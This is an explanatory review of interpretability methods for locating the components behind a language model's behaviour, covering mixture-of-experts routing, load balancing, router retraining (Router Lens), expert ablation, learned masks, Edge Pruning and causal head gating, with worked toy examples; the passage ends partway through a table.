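# Finding the components behind a model's behaviour: trained routing and training-free attribution

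## What it means for a component to be responsible for a behaviour

Component attribution means trying to trace a neural network's behaviour to particular parts of the network. A behaviour here is a pattern in the model's outputs, and a component is a part that a researcher can switch off, scale or replace individually. Component attribution belongs to interpretability, the study of how trained models work internally. Most recent work concerns large language models, which split text into small units called tokens and predict one token at a time.

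One such behaviour is context faithfulness, which means answering from the supplied text even where it contradicts what the model learned in training. In *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, a one-line document that credited Google with developing the iPod, then asked who had developed it. The model answered Apple, although the answer faithful to the document was Google.

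Some researchers look for the components behind a model's behaviour by training a selector, for instance by retraining the small network that controls which parts of the model run, and seeing which parts it comes to select. Others do no training and instead count how often each part runs, or remove parts and measure how much the behaviour degrades. The two approaches can pick out different components. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but some arises because "responsible" covers several properties that a component can have independently of one another.

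### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe each layer as a pair of additions. Every token has a running vector, the residual stream, to which the layer adds first the output of an attention block and then the output of a feed-forward network (FFN):

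$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_{\text{mid}})$$

The attention block contains several heads that work in parallel. Each head compares a token with the tokens before it, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those tokens. Only the heads move information between positions, so in the iPod example at least one head has to carry "Google" from the document to the place where the model answers. The feed-forward network handles each token separately. Its smallest units are neurons. Each neuron activates to the extent that the incoming vector matches its input weights, then adds its output vector in proportion to that activation. Heads and neurons all add to the same stream, so a researcher can ask how much each one contributed to the final prediction.

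A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts, of which only a few run for each token. A small network in each MoE layer, the router, scores the experts, and the *k* highest-scoring ones run. The layer's output is their weighted sum:

$$y = \sum_{i \in \text{top-}k} g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i(x)$ is the weight the router gives that output. Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of four models examined in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026), runs 8 of 128 experts in each of its 48 layers, so each token uses about 3.3 billion of the model's 30.5 billion parameters. Mixtral-8x7B, an older and coarser design, runs 2 of 8 experts per layer. Kimi K2 runs 8 of 384, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026).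 Some models also have shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router.

Experts are convenient for attribution because the model already switches them on and off as it runs, so forcing one on or off keeps the model fairly close to its normal operation. Attention heads and ordinary feed-forward blocks, by contrast, always run. The difficulty is that experts can be combined in so many ways. Choosing 8 experts out of 128 gives about 1.4 trillion possible sets for a single token in a single layer, and the router normally selects only one of them.

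### Load balancing

Without some counter-pressure, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give two reasons why developers prevent this. Favoured experts receive more training updates and come to dominate, which wastes the parameters of the rest. And large models keep their experts on different processors, so a crowded expert holds up all the others. The usual remedy is an extra term in the training loss:

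$$\text{LBL} = N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

$N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of routing slots that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. If four experts are used evenly, every share and every probability is ¼, and the term is 1. If two of the four each get half the slots, with an average probability of ½, the term is 2. Training lowers the term, which pushes the router towards using the experts evenly.

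*Understanding and Leveraging the Expert Specialization of Context Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Bai, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that a router trained to spread tokens across experts cannot freely choose the most suitable ones, so the experts it selects most often may not be the best suited to a task. The paper's method, Router Lens, therefore retrains the routers on the task before counting how often they select each expert.

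The strength of the argument depends on the batch of text over which developers compute the balance. Many training programs use only a handful of sequences, often all from one domain, so the router has to spread even a run of pure mathematics across all the experts. When Qiu and colleagues computed the balance over 512 sequences instead of 4 in a model with 3.4 billion parameters, average perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell from 8.167 to 8.038. Experts also began to specialise. With 4 sequences, no expert had a selection frequency above 0.15 on code or mathematics, while with 512, many exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. A control that used only a small random sample of tokens from the 512 sequences reached a perplexity of 8.041, so the improvement came mostly from the variety of text rather than the number of tokens.

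Some newer models drop the extra loss altogether. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes a scheme in which each expert has a bias that is used only when the router picks its top *k*; training lowers the bias of an overloaded expert and raises that of an idle one. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) lists Qwen3 among the models with a wide count and DeepSeek-V3 among those with biases, and says the bias scheme gives experts the most freedom to specialise. Measurements by Qiu and colleagues make that doubtful as a general rule: biases with a narrow count gave a perplexity of 8.521, worse than the ordinary loss, against 8.080 with a wide one. Some developers also still balance within single sequences. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes combining biases with a sequence-level loss that had a relatively high coefficient. The complaint by Bai and colleagues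 therefore depends on how each model was trained, and is weaker for some models than for others.

### Localisation

*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) defines localisation as finding which parts of a network matter for a chosen behaviour. The definition leaves out what those parts compute, so finding that an expert matters for faithful answers does not show whether it reads the document, suppresses the memorised answer, or merely puts the reply into the short form that the test requires.

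Defining a behaviour requires a dataset and a measure of the model's output. For context faithfulness, the dataset could be questions paired with altered documents, and the measure could be the model's score for the document's answer minus its score for the memorised one. Both choices affect which components a search finds. If the documents are unaltered, they agree with the model's memory, so components that recall facts from training and components that read the document both raise the correct answer's score, and the search can't distinguish them.

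The measure can mislead in a similar way. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues imagine prompts that ask which of two animals is bigger. A researcher who measures the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong animals hopes to find where the model stores its knowledge of animals, but will also find parts that make common words more likely. Adding the same prompts with "smaller" in place of "bigger" cancels the common-word effect on average, but only if the researcher averages the signed losses before comparing them, rather than taking the absolute difference for each prompt.

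Localisation also comes in degrees. To test a claim that certain parts matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues keep those parts as they are and replace everything else with values from a different input. The average change in the output measures what the claim leaves unexplained. They used this method to study how a two-layer transformer continues a repeated phrase, which earlier work had traced to a pair of cooperating heads. On a scale where 0% means doing no better than assuming that the two relevant second-layer heads do not matter, the textbook account explained 28.2% of the effect, and a version with more connections explained 48.6%. So a list of responsible components may include only parts that matter and still leave half of the behaviour unexplained.

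### Used, needed, or useful if it ran

Calling a component "responsible" for a behaviour can mean three different things. It can mean that the model uses the component when it shows the behaviour. It can mean that the model needs the component, so the behaviour gets worse without it. Or it can mean that the component would help if the model used it, whether or not the model does so now.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a toy MoE layer has four experts, A, B, C and D, which would add +1, +1, +3 and −1 to the correct answer's margin on every prompt in the dataset. Two experts run at a time, and the layer averages their outputs. The router always picks A and B.

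| Change to the layer | Experts that run | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 1 |
| Remove A, pass its weight to B | B at full weight | 1 |
| Remove A, leave its weight unassigned | B at half weight | 0.5 |
| Retune the router | A and C | 2 |

A researcher who counts selections concludes that A and B are the relevant experts, because they run on every token and the others never run. A second researcher, who removes one expert at a time and reassigns its weight, concludes that neither A nor B matters, because removing either one changes nothing. A third, who retunes the router, finds C.

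All three results are correct. A and B do produce the existing margin, and removing both at once brings it down to zero. Each is dispensable only because the other does the same job, and a test that removes one expert at a time cannot detect this duplication. The removal in the third row differs only in what happens to the spare weight, yet by that measure A and B are each worth half a point. (If the router filled A's place with its next choice, the margin would be 2 or 0, depending on whether C or D came third.) The retuned router could have paired C with B just as well as with A, so A's inclusion in a count of its selections would be arbitrary.

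Yoon and colleagues explain why training would leave a router on A and B when C is available by deriving how the loss reaches the router. For an expert outside the top *k*, the gradient on its score is exactly zero, because its output never entered the calculation. For an expert inside the top *k*, the gradient is proportional to the difference between that expert's output and the layer's combined output. In the toy layer, the outputs of A and B both equal the combined output, so their gradients are also zero and the loss on these prompts does not move the router. Load balancing does not help, because it depends on how often experts run, not on what they would have contributed. It would promote D as readily as C, and the router can satisfy it by sending other kinds of text to C and D. Retuning by ordinary gradient descent has the same problem on any single token, but it can still arrive at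 C because all tokens share the same router weights, so an update made on one prompt can raise C's score on another.

Real models also use components they barely need. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) removed up to seven of the eight active experts in one layer at a time of OLMoE, a small open model with 16 layers. In the layers they tested from the first to the tenth, the average loss rose by at most 0.083 nats, which corresponds to about 8% less probability on the correct next token. In the last layer, removing just two experts raised the average loss by 0.155 nats, and removing seven raised it by 0.431. Even there, the loss on the median token rose by less than 0.02 nats. Most of the increase came from a minority of tokens, on some of which the loss rose by more than 2.6 nats. This suggests that an expert is needed for particular tokens more than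 it is needed in general.

For the third question, Yoon and colleagues used solutions to mathematics problems that they had checked were correct. At each token, they compared the router's choice with 32 random alternatives of the same size, drawn from its higher-scoring experts. On most tokens the choice made almost no difference. In the final layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the alternatives on average gave the correct continuation a probability of one half or less on 6.9% of tokens. On those tokens, the router's set was the best of the 33 only 0.8% of the time, and the best set raised the probability of the correct continuation by 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain is due to chance, because the best of 33 candidates, judged against a known answer, will beat a typical one even if no expert is better in general. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement.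 Their result shows that better sets exist inside the unmodified model for individual tokens, but not that the same expert recurs in those sets, which is also needed to name a component.

*Awakening Dormant Experts* (Hu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) does name experts. It calls an expert dormant on a token if the expert would help there but the router scores it too low to select it. Its measure, Counterfactual Expert Impact, is the average rise in loss when an expert is removed from hard tokens on which the router had selected it. This measures how much the expert is needed where it ran. The paper also uses it as a guide to tokens where the expert did not run, which assumes that an expert's value carries over from one context to another.

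### Observation and intervention

Counting selections gives observational evidence, a record of what occurs together as the model runs. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl to set out what such evidence can support. For example, if a layer's activity predicts refusal, where a model declines a harmful request, a researcher can conclude that information about refusal is present in that layer, but not that the layer produces refusal, because something earlier in the network could cause both. The same caution applies to the risk difference, the score Fayyaz and colleagues use, which measures how much more often an expert runs on one set of prompts than on a contrasting set. An expert that runs more often on a question when a document comes first might be responding to the document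 or to the question's later position in the text.

Interventional evidence comes from changing a component and observing what happens to the output. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), knocking out one expert cut the probability of "brain" as the next word after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6% to 3.9%. This shows that the expert affects the prediction under this edit and on this prompt. In the terms of Joshi and colleagues, it does not establish that the expert is *the* mechanism, or that the effect will hold on new prompts. As the toy layer shows, removing the expert in a different way may also give a different answer. Researchers still often infer the effects of an intervention from observation alone. Engmann and colleagues point to methods that shrink MoE models by deleting the experts with the lowest usage figures. They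 tested four such statistics at five layers in each of three models, and none reliably predicted which of the active experts would do more damage if removed from a given token.

### What a method may need

Methods differ in the question they answer and in what they require from the researcher. The four separate requirements are updates to some parameters, labels that give the correct answer, contrasting pairs of prompts, and plain text for calibration.

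| Method | Parameter updates | Answer labels | Contrasting prompts | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router Lens (Bai and colleagues) | Yes, the routers | Yes | No | No |
| Comparison of alternative expert sets (Yoon and colleagues) | No | Yes, to check solutions | No | No |
| Risk difference (Fayyaz and colleagues) | No | No | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual Expert Impact (Hu and colleagues) | No | No | No | Yes |

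A training-free method leaves every weight alone but can still need thousands of checked answers. Zhang and colleagues similarly describe the ranking of components by the size of their activity as training-free but dependent on data. Probing is harder to classify. It leaves the language model unchanged but uses labels to train a separate predictor on the model's internal activity, so it is training-free only if one ignores the predictor.

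Hu and colleagues have the easiest data requirement to meet, about 1,000 tokens of ordinary web text, because the text itself shows which token comes next. But the

dataset and measure together define the behaviour being studied, and loss on difficult web text defines a very general one, predicting hard words well. This measure does not single out answering from a document. To isolate that behaviour, a researcher has to supply the distinction, through either answers that only a faithful model would give or prompts that differ in whether they include the document.

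## The case for retraining the router first

Router Lens, the method of Bai and colleagues, trains a model's routers on questions whose answers appear in an accompanying document, then counts which experts the retrained routers select. Bai and colleagues think load balancing makes such counts unreliable without the retraining. Earlier researchers had relied on counts from the original routers, assuming that the experts a model selects most often on a task matter most for it.

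### Why a pretrained router might overlook good experts

Developers multiply the load-balancing term by a coefficient, λ, before adding it to the prediction loss. A larger λ evens out the use of experts, but it can harm prediction when balancing conflicts with specialisation, as *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* notes. If one expert would be the best choice for 60% of the tokens in document questions but the balancing term holds it to 20%, the rest of those tokens go to experts that handle them less well, which raises those experts' counts. A researcher reading the counts would see several moderately used experts and couldn't tell that one is much better than the others.

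Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ban&Pick* that most routing decisions settle well before the end of pretraining, while the experts keep learning for the rest of the run. They cite reports that around 60% of routing decisions in OLMoE had settled after 1% of pretraining, and about 80% in OpenMoE, another open model, after 40%. On this account, the routing is largely set while the experts are still undertrained and balancing caps how often any of them can run. An expert that later becomes very good at something still runs at roughly the old rate.

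To test whether the router underuses some experts, Chen and colleagues forced individual experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite to run alongside the six that the router selects for each token. On Winogrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, adding one expert in an early layer raised accuracy by 1.81 percentage points. Adding three experts together raised it from 71.67% to 74.39%. The search that found these three was scored on Winogrande itself, so part of the gain is probably luck. On ordinary web text, each was already among the three most-selected experts in its layer. The result supports the claim that routers use some good experts too rarely, but counting how often each expert is selected would also have shortlisted these three.

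Yoon and colleagues provide better evidence that a router can learn to choose well while the experts stay fixed. They retrained only the last layer's router in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B, which holds less than 0.001% of either model's parameters. On each difficult token, they sampled alternative sets of experts, ran them, and adjusted the router slightly to favour the best set if it beat the router's own choice. They trained on about 2,000 checked solutions to mathematics problems. On new competition problems, both models became slightly more likely to succeed in at least one of several attempts.

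Hindsight may have inflated the results of Yoon and colleagues' earlier comparison of 33 expert sets, but it can't explain a gain on new problems. The gain was small, and they present it as a check that better routing is achievable, not as a method for improving models. The retrained router chose the best of the 33 sets on 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6% but still below the roughly 3% expected from choosing at random.

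None of this isolates load balancing as the cause. Bai and colleagues tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B and Mixtral-8x7B, all older than the models that *Seeing but Not Thinking* describes as having looser balancing, and they did not compare models trained with different amounts of load balancing. Their experiments can show that retuning the router helps, but a router could need retuning for other reasons. For example, Yoon and colleagues derive that the prediction loss never evaluates the experts that did not run.

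### The procedure

Router Lens begins by dividing the model's parameters into those of the routers, $\theta_r$, and all the others, $\theta_o$, which include the experts, the attention heads and the word embeddings. Training then changes only the first group:

$$\min_{\theta_r} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f(x;\theta_r,\theta_o)\big) \quad \text{with } \theta_o \text{ fixed}$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is a prompt, and the loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ measures how far the model's output is from the labelled answer. One prompt includes a document that names the first person on the moon as "Paul" and asks for an answer based on that document. The loss falls when the model becomes more likely to answer "Paul". Since the experts are frozen, training can lower the loss only by changing which experts the routers select or how much weight each one gets.

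The training needs little computation but a fair amount of data. Bai and colleagues used a single GPU and made one pass over each of three large datasets, which have about 69,000 to 99,000 training examples each, and three passes over two smaller ones, which have 3,000 and 4,000.

The second step runs the retuned model over the training data and computes a context-dependence ratio for every expert in every layer. For expert $i$ of a given layer, the ratio is

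$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{n_{ij}}{k\,L_j}$$

$N$ is the number of prompts, $L_j$ is the number of tokens in prompt $j$, and $n_{ij}$ is the number of those tokens on which the expert ran, regardless of the weight the router gave it. In OLMoE, where *k* is 8, an expert that runs on 60 of a prompt's 200 tokens scores 60/200 ÷ 8, or 0.0375, on that prompt. The ratio is the average of these scores over all prompts. The ratios within a layer add up to 1, so if OLMoE used a layer's 64 experts equally, each would have a ratio of about 0.016.

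The last step is to label the *k* experts with the highest ratios in each layer as context-faithful. If *k* is the number of experts that run per token, this selects 8 in each of OLMoE's 16 layers, or 128 of its 1,024 experts. In Mixtral it selects 2 of the 8 in each layer, or a quarter of the model's experts.

Bai and colleagues object to selection counts because balancing distorted the router that produced them, so they replace the router and count again. The ratio is still a selection count, which means an expert that contributes 40% of a layer's output on a token counts the same as one that contributes 2%. The count also covers every token in the prompt, most of which usually belong to the document, so an expert that specialises in encyclopaedia prose could score well without doing anything when the model answers.

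The context-dependence ratio is calculated from one set of prompts, with no baseline subtracted, so an expert that runs on everything will score high. The risk difference used by Fayyaz and colleagues compares two sets, so an expert that is equally active on both scores zero. Chen and colleagues found an expert in the fourth layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B that was highly active on mathematics, code and general questions alike. Suppose one expert has a ratio of 0.10 on document questions and 0.10 on all other text, while a second has 0.06 on document questions and 0.01 elsewhere. Router Lens ranks the first above the second, although only the second has a higher ratio on document questions than on other text. The formula also doesn't subtract each expert's ratio under the original router, which would at least show which experts' ratios the retuning had raised.

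The name "context-faithful" is therefore based entirely on the training data. Bai and colleagues also retuned routers on MemoTrap, which tests whether models repeat memorised text and involves no supporting document. Accuracy rose from 56.6% to 89.0% in OLMoE and from 63.5% to 86.4% in MiniCPM. They reasonably take this as a sign that the method works beyond context-dependent tasks. It also means that successful retuning does not by itself show whether the experts involved have to do with documents.

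### Accuracy after retuning

The main experiment used five question-answering datasets. SQuAD, Natural Questions (NQ) and HotpotQA pair questions with ordinary text, and HotpotQA requires combining several paragraphs. NQ-Swap and ConfiQA alter the documents to contradict known facts, so they test context faithfulness more directly. The table gives exact match (the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer) before and after Bai and colleagues retuned the routers on each dataset.

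| Model | SQuAD | NQ | HotpotQA | NQ-Swap | ConfiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 26.6 → 80.5 | 18.3 → 62.4 | 27.0 → 60.4 | 28.1 → 76.4 | 38.7 → 76.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 25.2 → 83.6 | 25.9 → 65.1 | 30.8 → 61.7 | 27.4 → 82.2 | 19.1 → 75.3 |
| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | 45.8 → 80.5 | 35.1 → 61.1 | 38.9 → 60.7 | 42.8 → 71.7 | 38.6 → 65.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 21.1 → 49.6 | 19.6 → 44.0 | 25.5 → 57.0 | 16.3 → 64.1 | 12.3 → 67.6 |

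Training every weight in OLMoE brought it to 81.6 on SQuAD and 62.1 on NQ, about the same as retuning the routers alone. This is probably the best support for the claim that the pretrained experts could already do most of what the task required. On the altered documents, retuning the routers fell short of full training. With full training, OLMoE reached 88.3 on NQ-Swap, 12 points more than with retuned routers, and MiniCPM reached 90.4, almost 19 points more.

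Retuning also did little damage on other tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, OLMoE scored 50.5 before any training and 48.0 after Bai and colleagues retuned its routers on NQ-Swap. Full training on the same data lowered the score to 32.1. MiniCPM lost at most half a point from retuning.

The size of the gains on the question-answering sets partly reflects the measure. Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer inside a longer sentence, whereas F1, which measures word overlap with the reference, gives some. Untuned OLMoE scored 26.6 on SQuAD by exact match but 49.4 by F1, so some of the answers marked wrong contained the right words. On NQ-Swap, tuning raised its F1 from 40.5 to 77.8, a large gain but about 11 points smaller than the gain in exact match. The original routing can also do better than its low starting score. A prompting method designed to encourage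 faithfulness raised exact match on NQ-Swap from 28.1 to 46.1 with no training.

Bai and colleagues considered another explanation, that the newly selected experts were better at combining facts but no better at using the document. They tested this on CounterFact, a dataset of simple questions for which the document supplies a false answer that the model has to repeat. Exact match rose from 24.1 to 100 in OLMoE and from 37.0 to 99.8 in MiniCPM. These questions need almost no reasoning, so the result makes that explanation unlikely. However, a model that had learned a simple rule, such as copying a name from the document, would probably also score near 100, and faithfulness on such prompts may involve nothing more than that.

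To check that the chosen experts matter, Bai and colleagues masked them in the retuned models by setting their weights to zero. Exact match on NQ-Swap fell by 73.2% in OLMoE and 44.2% in MiniCPM. Both models then scored lower than they had before retuning, whether these figures are percentage points or proportions of the retuned score. Masking an equal number of the experts that the original router had favoured caused smaller falls.

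This shows that the retuned models need the chosen experts, but the comparison between the two groups is uneven. Router Lens picks the experts that the new router uses most, so masking them removes more of each layer's normal output than masking experts it uses less. The larger fall would be likely even if both groups were equally good at using a document. Masking the most-used experts in every layer might also impair the model on any task. Masking both groups in the original model, or choosing groups that run equally often, would have been a fairer test.

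In another experiment, Bai and colleagues retuned the router of one layer at a time. Retuning a single early layer substantially improved OLMoE's performance on NQ-Swap, while MiniCPM gained almost nothing from any single layer. They suggest that each routing decision has more influence in OLMoE because it has more experts and runs more of them per token. When they retuned the first layer, then the first two, and so on, both models improved until the gains levelled off. They attribute the levelling off to experts in different layers doing the same job. Yet Router Lens selects the same number of experts in every layer, including layers where retuning adds little, and has no threshold for deciding that a layer contains no context-faithful experts.

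The evidence on whether the same experts serve different tasks is mixed. Bai and colleagues recorded how often each context-faithful expert ran for 1,000 prompts from each dataset, then plotted the prompts on a two-dimensional map that places similar patterns close together. Prompts from different datasets formed separate clusters, so no fixed group of experts seems to handle every document question in the same way. But models with routers retuned on one dataset consistently did better on the others than the untuned models. The routers had evidently learned something general. They may have learned to choose experts that help with documents, but all five datasets also share a prompt template and call for short answers, and learning to answer briefly would carry over just as well.

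### Attention to the document

Only attention heads can carry information from the document to the answer, so Bai and colleagues also examined the heads, whose weights had not changed. Experts add their outputs to the residual stream, which the heads read, so routing to different experts in one layer can make an unchanged head in a later layer attend to different words.

For each layer, they took the attention that the last token of the prompt pays to each earlier token, averaged it over the heads, and added up the share that went to the document. If $\alpha_{\text{base}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{rt}}$ are these shares in the original and router-tuned models, the context attention gain is the average over prompts of

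$$\frac{\alpha_{\text{rt}} - \alpha_{\text{base}}}{\alpha_{\text{base}}}$$

For instance, a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 is a gain of 0.5. A second measure, the answer attention gain, uses the same calculation but covers only the words in the document that contain the answer.

On NQ-Swap, both gains were positive in the middle and deep layers of OLMoE and MiniCPM. In one example where the document's answer was "1964", the original OLMoE got the question wrong and the retuned model got it right, with increased attention to the document and to "1964" in layers 6 and 12. Bai and colleagues propose that the model "thinks twice", first scanning the whole document in the middle layers and then concentrating on the answer in the deeper layers. Using the logit lens, which reads off the prediction implied by each layer's output, they also found that the correct answer became substantially more probable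 in the deeper layers of the retuned models.

The proposal fits the frozen-heads design well because it explains how rerouting could make a model more faithful without adding any new components for reading. But the measurements compare whole models, so they don't show which experts produced the extra attention. They are also relative, so a tiny increase can look like a large gain for words that received almost no attention at first.

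Bai and colleagues also compared models with different numbers of retuned layers and found a correlation of 0.95 between the gain in attention to the answer and the gain in accuracy. Retuning more layers could raise both independently, so the correlation doesn't show whether the extra attention causes the better answers. Increasing attention to the answer directly, without changing the routers, could test this.

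### Two limits

Bai and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their approach. The first is that Router Lens requires training the router, so it can't identify experts zero-shot (without examples of the task) or in any other setting that rules out training. Each new behaviour needs its own prompts with reference answers and a new round of training before the counting can begin. The smallest training set they report, for a summarisation task, has 2,000 examples.

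The second limit is that Bai and colleagues need labelled answers again to fine-tune the experts they have found. They write that they have no way to improve the experts' use of context directly without additional supervision or optimisation.

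## Learned masks and gates in models without a router

Most of the language models that interpretability researchers have studied, such as GPT-2 and Llama 3, have no router to retrain and no routing selections to count. Researchers can add their own selector, called a learned mask. It has one trainable value per component, which scales that component's output while the model's own weights stay fixed. Router Lens, by contrast, trains a selector that is already part of the model.

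### How a learned mask works

The usual aim is to find a small set of parts that still produces the behaviour when everything else is turned off. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 attention heads, so there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of heads, too many to try one by one. Gradient descent can search much faster, but it works by making small changes, and a head that must be either on or off can't be changed by a small amount.

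Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, get around this with a technique from earlier work by Louizos and colleagues. Each part has one trainable number, $a$. At every training step, the method draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes the part's gate, $z$:

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\frac{u}{1-u} + a\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1.2\,s - 0.1)\big)$$

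The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The second formula stretches that range slightly and clips values below 0 or above 1, so the gate can be exactly 0 or exactly 1, and in between it changes smoothly with $a$. When $a$ is 0, the gate takes an intermediate value about 95% of the time. The gate is exactly 1 about 92% of the time when $a$ is 4, and exactly 0 about 92% of the time when $a$ is −4. Training can therefore move a part gradually from usually being partly on to almost always being fully on or off.

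The loss has two terms that pull in opposite directions:

$$\mathcal{L} = D(\text{full model},\ \text{masked model}) + c\sum_i z_i$$

$D$ measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the full model's, and $c$ is the penalty for keeping a part. A low $c$ keeps nearly every part, while a high $c$ removes parts that the behaviour needs. Bhaskar and colleagues set a target for the share of parts to remove and adjust $c$ during training until the mask reaches that target. At the end, gates above a threshold such as 0.5 become 1 and the rest become 0.

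Edge Pruning puts gates on the connections between components rather than on the components themselves. A closed gate replaces the connection's value with the value it carries on a corrupted prompt, such as the same sentence with a different name, rather than with zero. The researcher therefore has to supply pairs of prompts. The connections that remain form a circuit. In two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, Edge Pruning recovered the correct circuits exactly. In CodeLlama-13B, it kept 1,041 of about 3.9 million connections, and this circuit evaluated 79.25% of a set of true-or-false logic expressions correctly, compared with 82% for the full model.

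### When two heads do the same job

More than one set of components can be sufficient. Suppose a model answers questions about a document using three heads. Heads A and B each copy the document's answer to the place where the model replies, and one copy is enough. Head C puts the reply into the right form. The fidelity loss is 1 for each of these two jobs that no kept head does, and each kept head adds a penalty of 0.2.

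| Heads kept | Fidelity loss | Price of heads | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Two masks tie for the lowest total, and which one a run reaches depends on chance. Suppose that partway through training, A's gate is on in 85% of the random draws and B's in 75%. B makes a difference only in the 15% of draws where A is off, so keeping B lowers the loss by 0.15 on average. That is less than the penalty for keeping it, so training turns B's gate on less often. A makes a difference in the 25% of draws where B is off, which outweighs its penalty, so training turns A's gate on more often. Each change reinforces the other until A is always on and B always off. If B had been slightly ahead, the run would have kept B instead.

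A single run of this search will return either A and C or B and C. A researcher who repeats the search and reports only the heads that appear every time will name C alone, and may wrongly conclude that no head needs to copy the answer.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same thing on a large scale in GPT-2. They used a standard test in which the model reads a sentence such as "Ana and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to" and has to continue with "Ana". They trained 20 masks over the model's connections, each from a different random starting point, and set removed connections to zero. The masks kept 987 connections on average, and the masked model ranked the right name above the other in 99.95% of cases. Together the masks used 6,560 different connections, of which only 20 appeared in every mask.

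Chen, Jin and colleagues take this as evidence against the assumption that each task has a single mechanism. Their masks still share some connections, though. Each mask kept about 3% of the available connections, and 20 random selections of that size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them. By intersecting masks from repeated searches and testing what remained, they found a chain of three connections that reached 86.7% accuracy with everything else turned off. Removing any one of the three from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, so the model evidently has other routes to the answer when one is missing. Removing any two lowered accuracy to about 31%.

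How much the masks agree also depends on the fidelity term. In 12 Edge Pruning runs on each of three tasks, Bhaskar and colleagues found that two circuits for the same task typically shared 50–70% of the connections found in either one. Their loss compares the masked model's probabilities for every possible next word with the full model's. Chen, Jin and colleagues reran Edge Pruning on the names test with that loss, and their least similar pair of circuits shared 34%. With a loss that depends only on the correct answer, the figure fell to 6.4%. Matching the whole output constrains the mask more tightly, but it also keeps connections unrelated to choosing between the two names. A researcher can therefore get more repeatable masks by defining the behaviour more broadly, but the result is less specific.

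Training masks is only one source of the ambiguity. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) studies networks small enough to test exhaustively and reports several circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour with no error. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that in real language models, alternative groups of neurons are common when the model's confidence in its answer is low and rarer when it is high.

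### Causal head gating

A mask that selects the smallest sufficient set of heads drops both useless and harmful ones. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by sorting heads into those that help with a task (facilitating), those that make the model worse at it (interfering), and those that are irrelevant.

Each head has a gate between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output before the model combines it with the other heads' outputs. Gradient descent adjusts the gates to make a set of target texts more likely, which raises the gates of helpful heads and lowers those of harmful ones. Training does not push an irrelevant head's gate either way, so that gate may finish near 1 only because it started there, and the researcher cannot then distinguish it from the gate of a head that the task needs.

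To tell them apart, Nam and colleagues fit the gates twice, under opposite pressures. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

where $G_{\ell,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is its target text. The second term uses the inverse of $\sigma$, which rises as a gate rises. A positive $\lambda$ therefore pushes all gates towards 1 and a negative $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. The method limits this pressure so that the prediction term wins wherever a head matters to the task. Both fits start from the same gates, the result of a preliminary fit with $\lambda$ at 0, because two separate random starts could lead to different sets of heads for reasons unrelated to the pressure.

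Let $G^+$ be a head's gate after the upward pressure and $G^-$ its gate after the downward pressure. These two values give three scores. The gate values in this table are invented.

| Role | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Facilitation: $G^-$ | Interference: $1-G^+$ | Irrelevance: $G^+(1-G^-)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Interfering | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
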